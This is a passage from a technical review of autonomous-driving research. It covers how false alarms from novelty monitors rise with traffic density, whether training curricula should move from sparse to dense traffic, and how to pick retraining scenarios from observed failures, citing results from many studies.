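The false-alarm rate probably rises as traffic gets denser. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, looked for unfamiliar traffic by monitoring the errors of a model that predicts where other vehicles will go. They created the unfamiliar cases by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre. With thresholds that caught 95% of these cases, their best method also flagged 24% of ordinary cases on highways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense, unstructured city traffic. All five competing methods also got worse in that order.

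Monitors probably have more trouble recognising an unusual prediction error in complex traffic because large errors come and go more often there. Guo and Su found that prediction errors alternate between a low and a high level. On highways, the probability of switching level was 0.15 when cars followed one another steadily and 0.32 in stop-and-go traffic. At busy city junctions and among many pedestrians, it was about 0.9. The three datasets also differ in country and road type, so density may explain only part of the increase.

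Unfamiliar surroundings can cause false alarms. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports 0.34 false alarms per minute for a monitor in ordinary city driving and 7.5 per minute on unfamiliar highway recordings. The city figure is based on only two alarms, and the monitor took fewer readings per second there, which makes alarms less likely. But even 0.34 per minute is about 20 an hour. Limiting false alarms more strictly can mean missing most events. *BATON* (2026) tested models on the related task of predicting when control will pass between a driver and the car's automation. At one false alarm per hour, the best models caught between 2% and 28% of these transitions, depending on the type.

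Time to collision, a simple physical measure, might be a better warning than novelty or disagreement. It fell below 1.5 seconds in 19 of the truck study's 300 DiFS runs, and 9 of those 19 ended in a crash. That is a much higher share of correct alarms than Wintel and colleagues found for disagreement, but the search had made these runs unusually dangerous.

To find out which signal works in dense traffic, a tester could run the same monitors at several densities with fixed thresholds, and report false alarms per hour and the share of failures caught in each cluster. Separate results for each cluster are useful because a monitor that catches most collisions may miss stalls. When a car has stopped and will not restart, its view may hardly change and all its plans may keep it stationary, so neither novelty nor disagreement would necessarily rise.

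## Whether to train from sparse to dense traffic

A curriculum determines which training scenarios a learner meets and when. Designers who order driving scenarios by traffic usually start with few cars and add more. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from two papers by Luca Anzalone and colleagues, published in 2021 and 2022. Anzalone's team trained controllers in CARLA in stages, each with more vehicles and pedestrians than the last, and used criteria such as a minimum share of successful drives to decide when to move up. *CurricuVLM* (2025) describes a 2023 curriculum that starts with lane keeping in sparse traffic and adds collision avoidance and lane changes as traffic gets denser.

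The argument for this order has three premises:

1. Dense traffic requires skills that sparse traffic does not exercise, such as judging short gaps.
2. A controller learns these skills faster if it can already keep its lane.
3. Habits from sparse traffic do not get in the way of later learning.

If all three are true, starting with sparse traffic saves training time without any drawback. The alternatives are to start with dense traffic, to draw scenarios at random, or to choose what the learner practises next based on its results so far.

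### A merge that needed an easier start

*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest case for starting with fewer cars. The controller had to merge into a 150 m lane where cars drove at about 5 m/s, sometimes less than 2 m apart, and only some of the drivers would yield. When it trained directly in dense traffic, with 10 to 14 cars, it learned to stay still on the ramp. Bouton and colleagues avoided this by first training the controller with 5 to 12 cars.

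The controller probably stopped because, as with the other rewards that favour standing still, it crashed too often early in training for driving to earn more than standing still. The reward was 1 for reaching a goal 50 m past the merge and −1 for a collision, discounted by 5% per step. If a typical crash comes after 20 steps and a typical success after 40, then at the start of the drive a success is worth 0.13 and a crash −0.36, so moving is better than standing still only if fewer than 26% of drives end in a crash. With fewer cars, some gaps open by themselves, and the controller can learn that merging earns more reward than standing still.

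This is good evidence for an easier start, but not for learning to keep the lane first. The car followed a fixed path and controlled only its acceleration, so it had no lane keeping to learn. The first stage wasn't very sparse either. Its 33 to 80 cars per kilometre overlapped with the dense stage's 67 to 93. Starting with fewer cars solved a problem that rewarding the car for moving forward at each step might also have solved, but Bouton and colleagues expected such a reward to need more tuning.

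*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) found a similar benefit. Controllers that had already trained in easy and medium traffic learned to handle hard traffic faster than controllers that started from scratch, and averaged 22 m/s in it, compared with 18 m/s for the others. But a controller that starts from a trained model has trained for more steps in total, so a fair comparison would give the controllers that started from scratch the same number of extra steps.

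In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a controller was trained with 5 vehicles, then 10, then 12. Its training loss jumped each time the number rose and settled after two updates. The quick recovery fits the idea that a controller that can already drive adapts quickly to denser traffic. The jump could mean that the controller still had something to learn after training in sparser traffic, or just that even a perfect controller has a higher loss in denser traffic.

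### Varied drivers instead of more cars

Domain randomisation trains a controller on random scenarios or traffic parameters. One reason to use it is that learned controllers can overfit to the traffic density they train in, as Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) kept traffic density fixed during training and randomised how the other cars drove. Each car had its own top speed, following gap, and limits on acceleration and braking. On the freeway, cars also differed in how readily they changed lanes. The merging controller trained at about 16 vehicles per kilometre and the freeway controller at about 11. They then tested both controllers in a more realistic traffic simulation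 and raised the arrival rate, with 1,000 drives per setting. The first row for each task below has the same arrival rate as in training.

| Task | Arrival probability per second | Success, trained among identical drivers (%) | Success, trained among varied drivers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.56 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| | 0.72 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| | 0.89 | 91.9 | 98.2 |
| Freeway | 0.14 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
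| | 0.18 | 93.9 | 99.8 |
| | 0.20 | 66.5 | 99.9 |

The controllers trained among identical drivers got worse as traffic increased. On the freeway, a 43% rise in arrivals made a third of drives fail. The performance of the controllers trained among varied drivers hardly changed, although they had never trained at the higher arrival rates either.

This weakens the premise that dense traffic requires skills that sparse traffic can't teach. One likely reason is that varied drivers create pockets of dense traffic. Cars queue behind a slow one, so the gaps there are short even when the average density is low. Top speed was indeed the most important parameter to vary in the merging task. When Lin and colleagues randomised every other parameter but gave all cars the same top speed, success in fully randomised traffic fell from 99.3% to 65.0%.

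The result may not extend to much denser traffic. At unchanged speeds, the heaviest merging traffic would have had only about 25 vehicles per kilometre, far fewer than in the dense merge of Bouton and colleagues. Randomisation also lowered the success rate among identical drivers. The merging controller trained among varied drivers succeeded in 91.6% of those drives, compared with 98.5% for the one trained among identical drivers.

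### Schedules that start dense

A controller trained in dense traffic also learns much of what it would learn in sparse traffic, since a car in a queue still has to hold its lane and follow bends. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021) compared 30 controllers to test the hypothesis that training in heavy inflow produces a controller that copes with a range of conditions. But the goal was to reduce congestion, so even a positive result would be weak evidence about crashes.

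The best case for starting dense comes from a search that did not assume any order. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, used an evolutionary method to find good training schedules. In each of 12 generations, 10 candidate controllers trained for 25,000 steps on different mixes of scenes. The best candidates passed on both their mix of scenes and their learned skills to the next generation. Ye and colleagues then averaged the winning mixes into a fixed schedule of six stages:

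| Training steps | Traffic |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25,000 | Dense, with short gaps |
| 25,000 to 75,000 | Smooth and well spaced |
| 75,000 to 150,000 | Fast, dense and abrupt |
| 150,000 to 250,000 | Sparse, with more road edges |
| 250,000 to 275,000 | Slow and well spaced, with more road edges |
| 275,000 to 300,000 | Smooth and well spaced |

Over five training runs, controllers trained on this evolved schedule succeeded in 85.4% of 100 test scenes from Waymo recordings. A conventional three-stage curriculum from easy to hard reached 81.0%, and random variation between runs would seldom produce a gap that large. On 83 scenes from a second dataset, nuScenes, the lead was smaller (69.2% against 66.5%) and could be due to chance. Collision rates there were similar, at 21.9% and 22.9%, but the car left the road in 5.3% of scenes under the evolved schedule and 9.2% under the easy-to-hard one. The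 long sparse stage with many road edges may explain that difference.

These results show that a schedule can work well without starting sparse, but not that starting dense helps. Density was only one of nine features that changed between stages, and Ye and colleagues did not test the same six stages in a different order. The search that produced the evolved schedule also took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as one run of the schedule. "Dense" is relative, since the busiest of the three candidate mixes the study describes in detail had only about 10 vehicles per kilometre.

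Ye and colleagues trained three copies of the same controller, one on each of those three mixes, and tested them in the same scene. The copy trained in the busiest traffic accepted a narrow gap and hit another car. The copy trained in the sparsest traffic avoided that car but then left the road. The third, trained in smooth traffic of medium density, finished the route. The training traffic may have affected the kind of failure, but with one scene and one copy per mix, the differences could easily be a coincidence.

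### Letting results choose the traffic

Adaptive selection uses the learner's results to choose its next scenarios. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes a common method. After each drive, the method scores the scenario by estimating how much the learner could still gain from it. It then either draws a new scenario at random or replays an old one, favouring those with high scores. In *LearningFlow* (2025), a variant of adaptive selection, a language model picks the sequence of traffic densities.

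Jiang and colleagues based their score on the error in the learner's predictions of its own reward. These predictions are accurate in scenarios so hard that the learner always fails, and in scenarios it has mastered. They are worst in scenarios at the limit of its ability, where the outcome keeps changing as it learns.

Abouelazm and colleagues used an extension of this method that also edits promising scenarios, for example by adding or removing a car, to train controllers that drive from camera images through CARLA junctions without traffic lights. The number of cars and obstacles in the selected scenarios rose gradually during training, with occasional dips, although no rule required this increase. This supports the idea that easier traffic is more useful early on.

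They then tested the controllers at junctions the controllers had not seen in training. Density here is the number of cars and obstacles as a fraction of the maximum allowed.

| Density | Success, fixed scenarios (%) | Success, random scenarios (%) | Success, adaptive selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 71 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 31 | 55 | 68 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 35 | 56 |

The advantage of adaptive selection over random scenarios grew from 9 to 21 percentage points as density increased. However, the adaptive controller's success rate at the highest density fell from 50% after 1 million updates to 37% after 1.25 million, so the 9-point lead in lighter traffic may be noise. Every failure was a collision with both methods at all three densities, so the choice of scenarios affected how often these controllers failed but not the type of failure. The study can't show whether adaptive selection is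 better than a fixed sparse-to-dense schedule because it did not test one.

### Density rules and adaptive selection at scale

Koprulu and colleagues compared adaptive scene selection with rules based on density. Their system, CL4AD, adds prioritised level replay to GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of scenes at once. They trained self-play controllers on 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenes from Waymo recordings. One alternative drew scenes uniformly at random, another favoured those with the fewest vehicles, and a third favoured those with the most.

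When CL4AD replays a stored scene, it picks scene $i$ with probability

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{r_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j r_j^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{l - l_i}{\sum_j (l - l_j)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the scene's rank by score (1 is the highest), $l$ is the number of selection rounds so far, and $l_i$ is the round in which the scene was last picked. The first term favours scenes with high scores, and the second favours scenes that the learner hasn't driven for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. The second term's weight is $\rho$ (0.1 or 0.3). Raising the temperature $\beta$ makes rank matter less. At $\beta = 1$, the first term makes the top scene 100 times as likely to be picked as the one ranked 100th. At 2 and 4, the values that Koprulu and colleagues used, the top scene is 10 times and about 3 times as likely.

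They tried seven scores, most of which estimate either regret or learnability. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in a scene and what the current controller $\pi$ achieves:

$$\text{regret} = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi)$$

Nobody knows the best controller $\pi^*$ for each scene, so regret has to be estimated. One estimate, MaxMC, is the highest return so far in that scene minus the controller's current predicted return.

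Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when the controller succeeds half the time. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) justify the formula intuitively by treating $p$ as the chance of a drive that teaches the learner something and $1-p$ as how much the learner can still improve. In a robot-navigation task, they found that common regret estimates matched learnability poorly and often favoured scenarios the robot had already mastered.

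These are the training savings of the best adaptive versions in reaching 99% success on unseen scenes:

| Training scenes | Saving over random selection | Comparison with the density rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A billion steps, 77% of the time | 40% faster than favouring sparse scenes, 66% faster than favouring dense ones |
| 10,000 | Over 55% of steps | Ahead of both |
| 80,000 | 72% of steps | Ahead of the sparse rule, level with the dense rule |

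With 1,000 scenes, the figures for random selection imply about 0.3 billion steps instead of 1.3 billion, if time is proportional to steps. At this scale, favouring dense scenes took about 1.8 times as long as favouring sparse ones. With 80,000 scenes the order reversed, and only the dense rule matched adaptive selection. The reason is unclear, and Koprulu and colleagues trained each method only twice at that scale, compared with three times at the others.

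Each density rule had a mild preference for sparse or dense traffic that stayed the same throughout training, so neither is a curriculum that moves from one to the other. With 1,000 scenes, the sparse rule still drew 30 to 41% of its scenes from the busier half, depending on the temperature. The experiment therefore compares two slightly different mixes of traffic, and it can't show whether a controller should train on sparse traffic before dense traffic.

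In the merging study, cars learned to stand still in dense traffic, but favouring dense scenes in GPUDrive didn't have that effect. The reward may explain the difference. In GPUDrive, a car gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, so a car that crashes once on the way to its goal still earns 0.25, more than a car that never moves. Starting with sparse traffic is less important when the penalty for early mistakes is so small.

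The 99% success rate includes cars that collided or left the road on the way to their goals. The test scenes were also short, with goals only about one second's drive away.

Another of the study's tests suggests that adaptive selection may have made controllers leave the road more often. Koprulu and colleagues scored how closely the controllers trained on 1,000 scenes matched human drivers. For staying on the road, the recorded drives themselves score 0.999. In log replay, random selection scored 0.80 on this measure, and the seven adaptive versions scored 0.42 to 0.65. Recorded drivers seldom leave the road, so a lower score probably means more road exits. All the methods scored about the same on collisions (0.75 to 0.77). The version that used learnability had the lowest road score, perhaps because its definition of success doesn't account for road exits. The study doesn't give these scores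 for the density rules.

### Why regret favours dense scenes and learnability sparse ones

During training with 1,000 scenes, the regret scores increasingly favoured scenes with more cars than average, while learnability shifted towards scenes with few. The learnability shift follows from how CL4AD calculates $p$, as the fraction of a scene's cars that reach their goals. One failure among 2 cars gives a $p$ of 0.5 and a learnability score of 0.25, while one among 20 gives a $p$ of 0.95 and a score of 0.0475. Late in training, when failures are rare, a single failure moves a sparse scene to the top of the ranking.

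This preference is partly due to chance. Suppose every car has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. A scene with 2 cars then scores 0.25 in about one drive in ten and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.024. A scene with 20 cars averages 0.045. By this measure the dense scene offers more to learn, but sparse scenes that have just had a failure rank above it. CL4AD reduces this effect by averaging the scores of recent drives.

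Regret estimates also reflect collisions that do not affect learnability. A car that always reaches its goal but hits another car in half of its drives has zero learnability, because it always succeeds. Its return is 1 without a collision and 0.25 with one, so its expected return is 0.625, and MaxMC gives a gap of 0.375 between its highest and expected returns. Such collisions are probably more common in dense scenes.

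Dense scenes also stay hard for longer in self-play, because each policy update changes the paths of all the cars and can create new conflicts. Twenty cars form 190 pairs that could conflict, compared with one pair for two cars. Each update in CL4AD draws on more than half a million interactions and can change the policy a lot, so old scores quickly become unreliable. Koprulu and colleagues therefore raised the temperature to make selection depend less on exact ranks. In log replay, the same scenes should get steadily easier, so the preference for dense scenes may be specific to self-play.

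Koprulu and colleagues averaged the ranks from MaxMC and a stricter learnability score that counts only arrivals without a collision or road exit. Early in training, the combined score did at least as well as either score alone. They suggest that it may select both dense and sparse scenes, but did not test this.

### Early habits and forgetting

Sparse traffic could teach a controller to drive fast and expect a clear road, habits it would then have to unlearn among other cars. The evidence for this is weak, because none of these studies trained the same controller on the same scenes in opposite orders. Ye and colleagues' schedule did better than an easy-to-hard one, which is consistent with this problem but has other possible explanations. Dense traffic can also teach a bad habit, as it did to the car that never left its ramp.

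The evidence is better for the opposite problem, in which later training erases earlier skills. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained controllers on four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which learns only from its latest drives, lost earlier skills after moving to new tasks. SAC, which stores and reuses old experience, kept them as long as enough of the old samples remained. CL4AD and the junction controllers of Abouelazm and colleagues also use PPO, but both keep returning to old scenarios.

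Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, found that the order of training can matter a great deal. They took planners that could already drive and trained them further on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group at a time. One of them, Diffusion Planner, started with a closed-loop driving score of 0.823 out of 1. These are its final scores after training in one order and in the reverse order:

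| Further training | Forward order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| All of the network | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Small added modules only | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Added modules, with replay of old examples | 0.828 | 0.786 |

In the forward order, the version with added modules averaged about 0.79 over the first six groups and fell to 0.32 after the last, labeled "stationary". It now failed 28 of the 48 test scenes that the planner had originally passed. With just 512 stored examples from each earlier group, it failed only one. The groups are not density levels, and their labels often describe the scenes poorly, so the drop isn't evidence specifically about standing traffic. Li and colleagues also found that much of the other planner's loss appeared as soon as it had learned each group, so forgetting was not the only problem.

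Both studies suggest that a sparse-to-dense curriculum should keep some sparse traffic in its later stages. Training on all seven groups in random order recovered much of the performance the planners had lost, and CL4AD prioritizes scenes it hasn't used recently, which has a similar effect. A controller that finishes its training in queues may no longer steer well at speed on an open road, and a test in dense traffic would not reveal this because the car rarely drives fast there.

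## Choosing training scenarios from observed failures

A table of failures by mode and traffic density shows where a controller fails, but the designer must still choose which failures to train on. The NoCrash results for CILRS show how much that choice depends on the selection rule.

### Three rules for one table

The simplest rule is to train on the most frequent failure. In the training town and weather, that was hitting a pedestrian in dense traffic, which ended 24% of drives under those conditions. A designer following this rule would build scenarios in which pedestrians step into the road.

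The most frequent failure depends on the traffic the controller will drive in. In regular traffic, CILRS hit vehicles in 7.7% of drives and pedestrians in 4%. In a mix of only regular and dense traffic, pedestrian collisions would be its most frequent failure only if more than 38% of its drives were in dense traffic.

A second rule is to pick the failure whose hazard rises most steeply with density, among those that can happen at every density. In NoCrash, these are static collisions and timeouts. CILRS timed out in 4 of 300 drives in both the empty town and dense traffic, while its static-collision hazard rose about fifteenfold. Training would therefore target static collisions, with scenes in which the car passes parked vehicles or steers back to the lane centre in a crowded street. The rule is good for finding skills that get worse in traffic, but it doesn't account for how common the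 failure is, and static collisions ended only 13% of dense drives.

The third rule keeps a failed drive, whatever its failure mode, if a reference driver avoids failing on the same route. The reinforcement-trained controller in *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* completed 95.4% of dense drives in the training town. CILRS failed 57% of dense drives there. If the traffic was the same in both tests, fewer than 5% of the drives were impossible, and at least 53 of those 57 percentage points were avoidable failures. Pedestrian collisions would then remain the largest group of avoidable failures, even if CILRS hit a pedestrian in every impossible drive. CARLA's autopilot failed 14 to 17% of these drives, so with it as the reference, we can't tell from the totals which group is largest.

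The rules work better together. A designer can use the third to discard hopeless drives, the first to divide the training budget, and the second to find less common failures that still deserve a minimum share. None of them accounts for how much harm a failure does.

The table of observed failures should pool several training runs. Codevilla and colleagues trained two CILRS controllers with different seeds, and a designer would have chosen scenarios for practising braking behind queues based on one controller's failures, but scenarios for practising restarting based on the other's.

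### From failure rates to a training set

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, come closest to turning such a table into a training set. Vision-language-action models are planners built on networks that process both images and text. The team rebuilt recorded streets in 3D and added a pedestrian who emerges from behind a vehicle. They sorted the scenes into four bins by how soon the car would reach the pedestrian, from 1.1 to 2 seconds. After each round of training, the failure rate $m_b$ in bin $b$ set that bin's share of the next round's new scenes:

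$$q_b = \frac{\max(m_b, \epsilon)}{\sum_{b'} \max(m_{b'}, \epsilon)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that every bin gets some scenes. Each round after the first had 400 new scenes. If the bins were traffic densities and the failure rates were those of CILRS (2.7%, 16.7% and 57.3%), the formula would assign 14 scenes to the empty town, 87 to regular traffic and 299 to dense traffic.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues compared ways of setting the quotas by training a planner called ReCogDrive for the same number of steps with each. Its collision-free rate on unseen streets was 0.751 when they updated the failure rates after every round, 0.723 when they kept the rates from the first round, and about 0.69 with equal or random quotas. These results support choosing scenes by failure rate, but the evidence for updating the rates is weaker because the gain over fixed rates was small and the test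 scenes came from only 20 recorded streets.

Those rates come from open-loop tests, which can mislead. A second planner, AutoVLA, also improved in open-loop tests, but in closed-loop tests the share of its drives with a pedestrian collision rose from 36% to 75%. Two rounds of closed-loop training then cut that share to 12%. A failure table should therefore come from closed-loop drives.

The bins measured urgency, so applying the same formula to traffic density is an extrapolation. None of the studies below breaks its results down by density either, though most separate at least some failure modes.

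### Correcting the planner's own mistakes

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected a planner's failures on the NAVSIM training scenes. The simulator flagged each planned path that led to an at-fault collision or left the road, and recorded when the failure happened and what the car hit or which road edge it crossed. The researchers then searched a library of paths driven by humans for one close to the failed path that would have been safe in the same scene. This gave 32,650 corrections. They trained the planner to produce the diagnosis of each failure and the corrected path, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

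The baseline was the same planner trained only on human driving. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no corrections | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Corrections, then reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

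Most of the safety gain over the baseline came from fewer road exits, which fell from 4.2% to 1.8% of scenes. The collision score hardly changed. Reinforcement learning alone made the planner drive further but collide more, and the corrections reversed the increase in collisions but slightly reduced its progress.

Reinforcement learning can also get stuck on scenes where every attempt fails. In the variant that many of these planners use, the planner makes several attempts at a scene and learns from how each attempt's score compares with the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, they all equal the average and the planner learns nothing from the scene.

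*Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a larger teacher model that compares each of the planner's poor attempts with the human driver's path and writes a report on what went wrong and how to change the steering or speed. The planner tries again with the report, and a new attempt that beats all the old ones joins the training batch. The planner doesn't receive these reports when it drives.

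On NAVSIM, this planner scored 91.0, while the same planner trained by reinforcement learning without the teacher scored 89.0. Every attempt scored badly in 1.08% of training scenes, compared with 2.73% without the teacher. The score for staying on the road was 98.1 with the teacher and 96.7 without it, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 98.9 with the teacher and 98.5 without it.

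The choice of scenes mattered about as much as the teacher. Luo, Chen and colleagues dropped scenes that the planner already handled reliably, which left 24,000 of the 85,000. Training on all 85,000 gave a score of 89.1, and training on 24,000 picked at random gave 88.9.

NAVSIM's four-second replays are too short to reveal most stalls, and they can't show whether a corrected path would provoke another driver.

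### Which human takeovers count as failures

Operators of test cars can also find failures by reviewing the moments when a safety driver takes over. Drivers sometimes intervene out of caution or because the sensors missed an object, not because the controller made a mistake.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, screened takeovers before training on them. They used a model of the traffic in the controller's training history to predict where each nearby road user would go. If a road user's movement was extremely unlikely under the model, they treated it as the reason for the takeover. If everyone moved as expected, they discarded the case.

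The screen correctly discarded 92.5% of 2,400 frames from ordinary driving, which stood in for casual takeovers, and 94.7% of 600 frames in which the car had failed to detect rubbish on the road. But it can only identify reasons for a takeover that involve other road users. If a safety driver took over because the car was drifting towards a wall while everyone else drove normally, the screen would discard the case, so it would miss the static collisions that the second selection rule picks out.

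For the training test, the team analysed 2,843 takeovers in two Chinese cities and rebuilt 100 cases of a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across and 100 of a car cutting in, using CARLA. They trained on fewer than 5% of the cases. A controller trained by replaying the recordings exactly collided in 45% of crossing tests and 42% of cut-in tests. A controller trained with DRARL, which also let the other road users vary their behaviour, collided in 0% and 6%.

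### Hard scenes that a driver can solve

A designer can generate failures instead of waiting for them. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) used a generator that makes one car in a recorded scene drive at the ego vehicle. They first tested its scenes with a rule-based driver that knew where every car would go. They then trained the generator to prefer scenes that this driver could finish without a collision. The number of unsolvable scenes in their test fell from 606, about 4% of the total, to 20.

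The AlignADV system also predicts the controller's probability $p$ of success in each scene and samples scenes in proportion to $1-p$. Unlike learnability, $p(1-p)$, this weight is highest for scenes that the controller always fails. Without a check on solvability, the system would give impossible scenes the highest weight.

The team trained on 382 scenes from Waymo recordings and tested on 98 others. "Hostile" traffic below includes a car that tries to cause a collision. The step counts are the number of steps it took for the crash rate to fall below 16% in normal traffic and 36% in hostile traffic.

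| Training scenes | Steps, normal | Steps, hostile | Final crash rate, normal (%) | Final crash rate, hostile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Not reached | Not reached | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| Hostile, random choice | 950,002 | 950,002 | 16.0 | 35.8 |
| Solvable hostile, random choice | 692,842 | 894,846 | 14.8 | 33.3 |
| Solvable hostile, chosen by past results | 913,249 | 784,701 | 14.9 | 35.0 |
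| Solvable hostile, chosen by predicted ability | 564,274 | 656,094 | 11.8 | 31.4 |

The full method took 41% fewer steps than random hostile scenes in normal traffic and 31% fewer in hostile traffic. In normal traffic, choosing scenes by past results was slower than choosing them at random, perhaps because the controller had changed since those results. The study reports crashes and route completion but doesn't divide crashes by type.

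### Changing how the other cars drive

*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025) describes a student-teacher curriculum in which a second learned program, the teacher, controls the other vehicles at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. Each scene starts with eight of these vehicles. At the easiest setting they help the learner through, and at the hardest they work together to block it. The difficulty rises when the learner succeeds in more than 75% of drives and falls when it succeeds in fewer than 25%. The learner also returns to easier levels 30% of the time to prevent forgetting.

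The baseline was an identical learner trained among CARLA's rule-based cars. These are the outcomes at junctions that neither had seen, in per cent of drives:

| Test traffic | Trained with | Success | Collision | Off road | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rule-based cars | Curriculum | 72 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| | Rule-based cars | 76 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Teacher, easiest | Curriculum | 65 | 31 | 0 | 4 |
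| | Rule-based cars | 43 | 38 | 1 | 18 |
| Teacher, hardest | Curriculum | 40 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| | Rule-based cars | 41 | 59 | 0 | 0 |

The paper describes the curriculum learner as safer in rule-based traffic, but its collision rate there was seven times the baseline learner's. The baseline learner often waited until every other car had left the junction, and sometimes ran out of time. The curriculum eliminated these timeouts but raised the collision rate by 18 percentage points. A designer who looked only at the success rates, 72% and 76%, would not see that the curriculum had replaced timeouts with collisions.

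### Fewer collisions, more stalls

Training against collisions can do the opposite, reducing collisions but leaving the car stuck more often. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the controllers trained on exact replays never got stuck. DRARL nearly eliminated collisions, but the car got stuck in about 18% of the crossing tests and 13% of the cut-in tests. The trade was still worthwhile, since the pass rates rose from 55% to 82% in the crossing tests and from 58% to 81% in the cut-in tests. When the team picked the start of the unusual behaviour at random, the car got stuck in 39% of crossing tests, which suggests that a wrong diagnosis makes the problem worse.

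Luo, Sheng and colleagues paired each pedestrian scene with an otherwise identical one without the pedestrian, so that the planner also learned when not to brake. Without this pairing, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but its progress in the scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224 because it had learned to brake everywhere.

Another worry is that hostile traffic teaches controllers to be too cautious. Mei and colleagues argue that when a crash is unavoidable, the controller gets the same penalty whatever it does, so it learns only that driving is dangerous. Their results give this limited support. Controllers trained on unfiltered hostile scenes completed 75.7% of the route in normal traffic, slightly more than the 73.7% completed by controllers trained on recordings alone. However, a crash was unavoidable in few of the hostile scenes, and a harsher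 generator might do more damage.

The evidence that unsolvable scenes waste training is also mixed. Biasing the generator toward solvable scenes cut training steps by 27% in normal traffic but only 6% in hostile traffic. The difference in final crash rates in normal traffic was within the variation between training runs. The filter can also discard useful scenes, because the rule-based driver responds to danger by braking, or by accelerating away from a car behind, and so may fail scenes that a driver could solve by steering.

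Memorisation is better documented. The controllers that practised on exact replays of a few takeovers still crashed in more than 40% of similar cases. Varying the other road users' behaviour helps, as does testing on streets not used in training. Near-duplicates should also count as one failure, or variants of a single awkward cut-in could fill much of the training set. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, removes duplicates with a similarity threshold set using about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. It then groups the remaining failures by their sequence of events, so two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions fall into the same group.

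New training can also weaken old skills. When Luo, Sheng and colleagues taught ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs after the pedestrian training, its collision-free rate with pedestrians fell from 0.765 to 0.669 after two rounds, then recovered to 0.733 after four. A single test at the end would have missed most of the drop. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* describes a safeguard, a fixed-size training set in which 15 to 25% of the data is new each round and at least 20% always comes from the original demonstrations.

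### A procedure with a full retest after every round

The steps below combine these methods. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, so the second column shows how well the evidence supports each step.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the traffic densities, the failure modes and the largest acceptable rise in each. Keep separate routes for training, for retests and for a final test. | Inference for the density grid; the data flywheel used separate scenes in this way |
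| 2. Train several copies of the controller with different seeds and drive them at every density, in closed loop and in reactive traffic. | Evidence: seeds changed CILRS's failures, log replay added rear-end collisions, and AutoVLA's open-loop gains reversed |
| 3. Repeat each failed drive with a reference driver and set aside those that it also fails. | Weak evidence from AlignADV |
| 4. Merge near-duplicates and calculate the failure rate for each mode at each density. | Inference |
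| 5. Divide the new training scenes by failure rate, with a minimum for every mode and density. | Evidence for bins of urgency; inference for density |
| 6. Pair each scene with one that lacks the hazard. | Evidence from the data flywheel |
| 7. Mix the new scenes with original data and older failures. | Evidence from studies of forgetting |
| 8. Retest every failure mode, including stalls, at every density. Keep the new version only if no rate has risen by more than the limit. | Evidence that one failure can replace another; inference that this rule prevents it |
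| 9. Recalculate the quotas and repeat. Use the final-test routes once, at the end. | Weak evidence for updating the quotas |

Others have proposed parts of this loop. *SPHINX* (2026) generates scenes from an explanation of each failure, adds them to the original data, then retrains and retests the controller. *Patronus* (2026) describes a planned rule like step 8, where a new version replaces the old one only if it does at least as well on both saved hard cases and ordinary driving. Its developers are still building that part.

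Step 8 needs a strict statistical threshold because it makes ten comparisons. It compares four kinds of failure (pedestrian collisions, vehicle collisions, static collisions and timeouts) at three traffic densities, leaving out the two combinations that can't occur in an empty town. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 40% of rounds. Testing each at the 0.5% level lowers this to about 5%.

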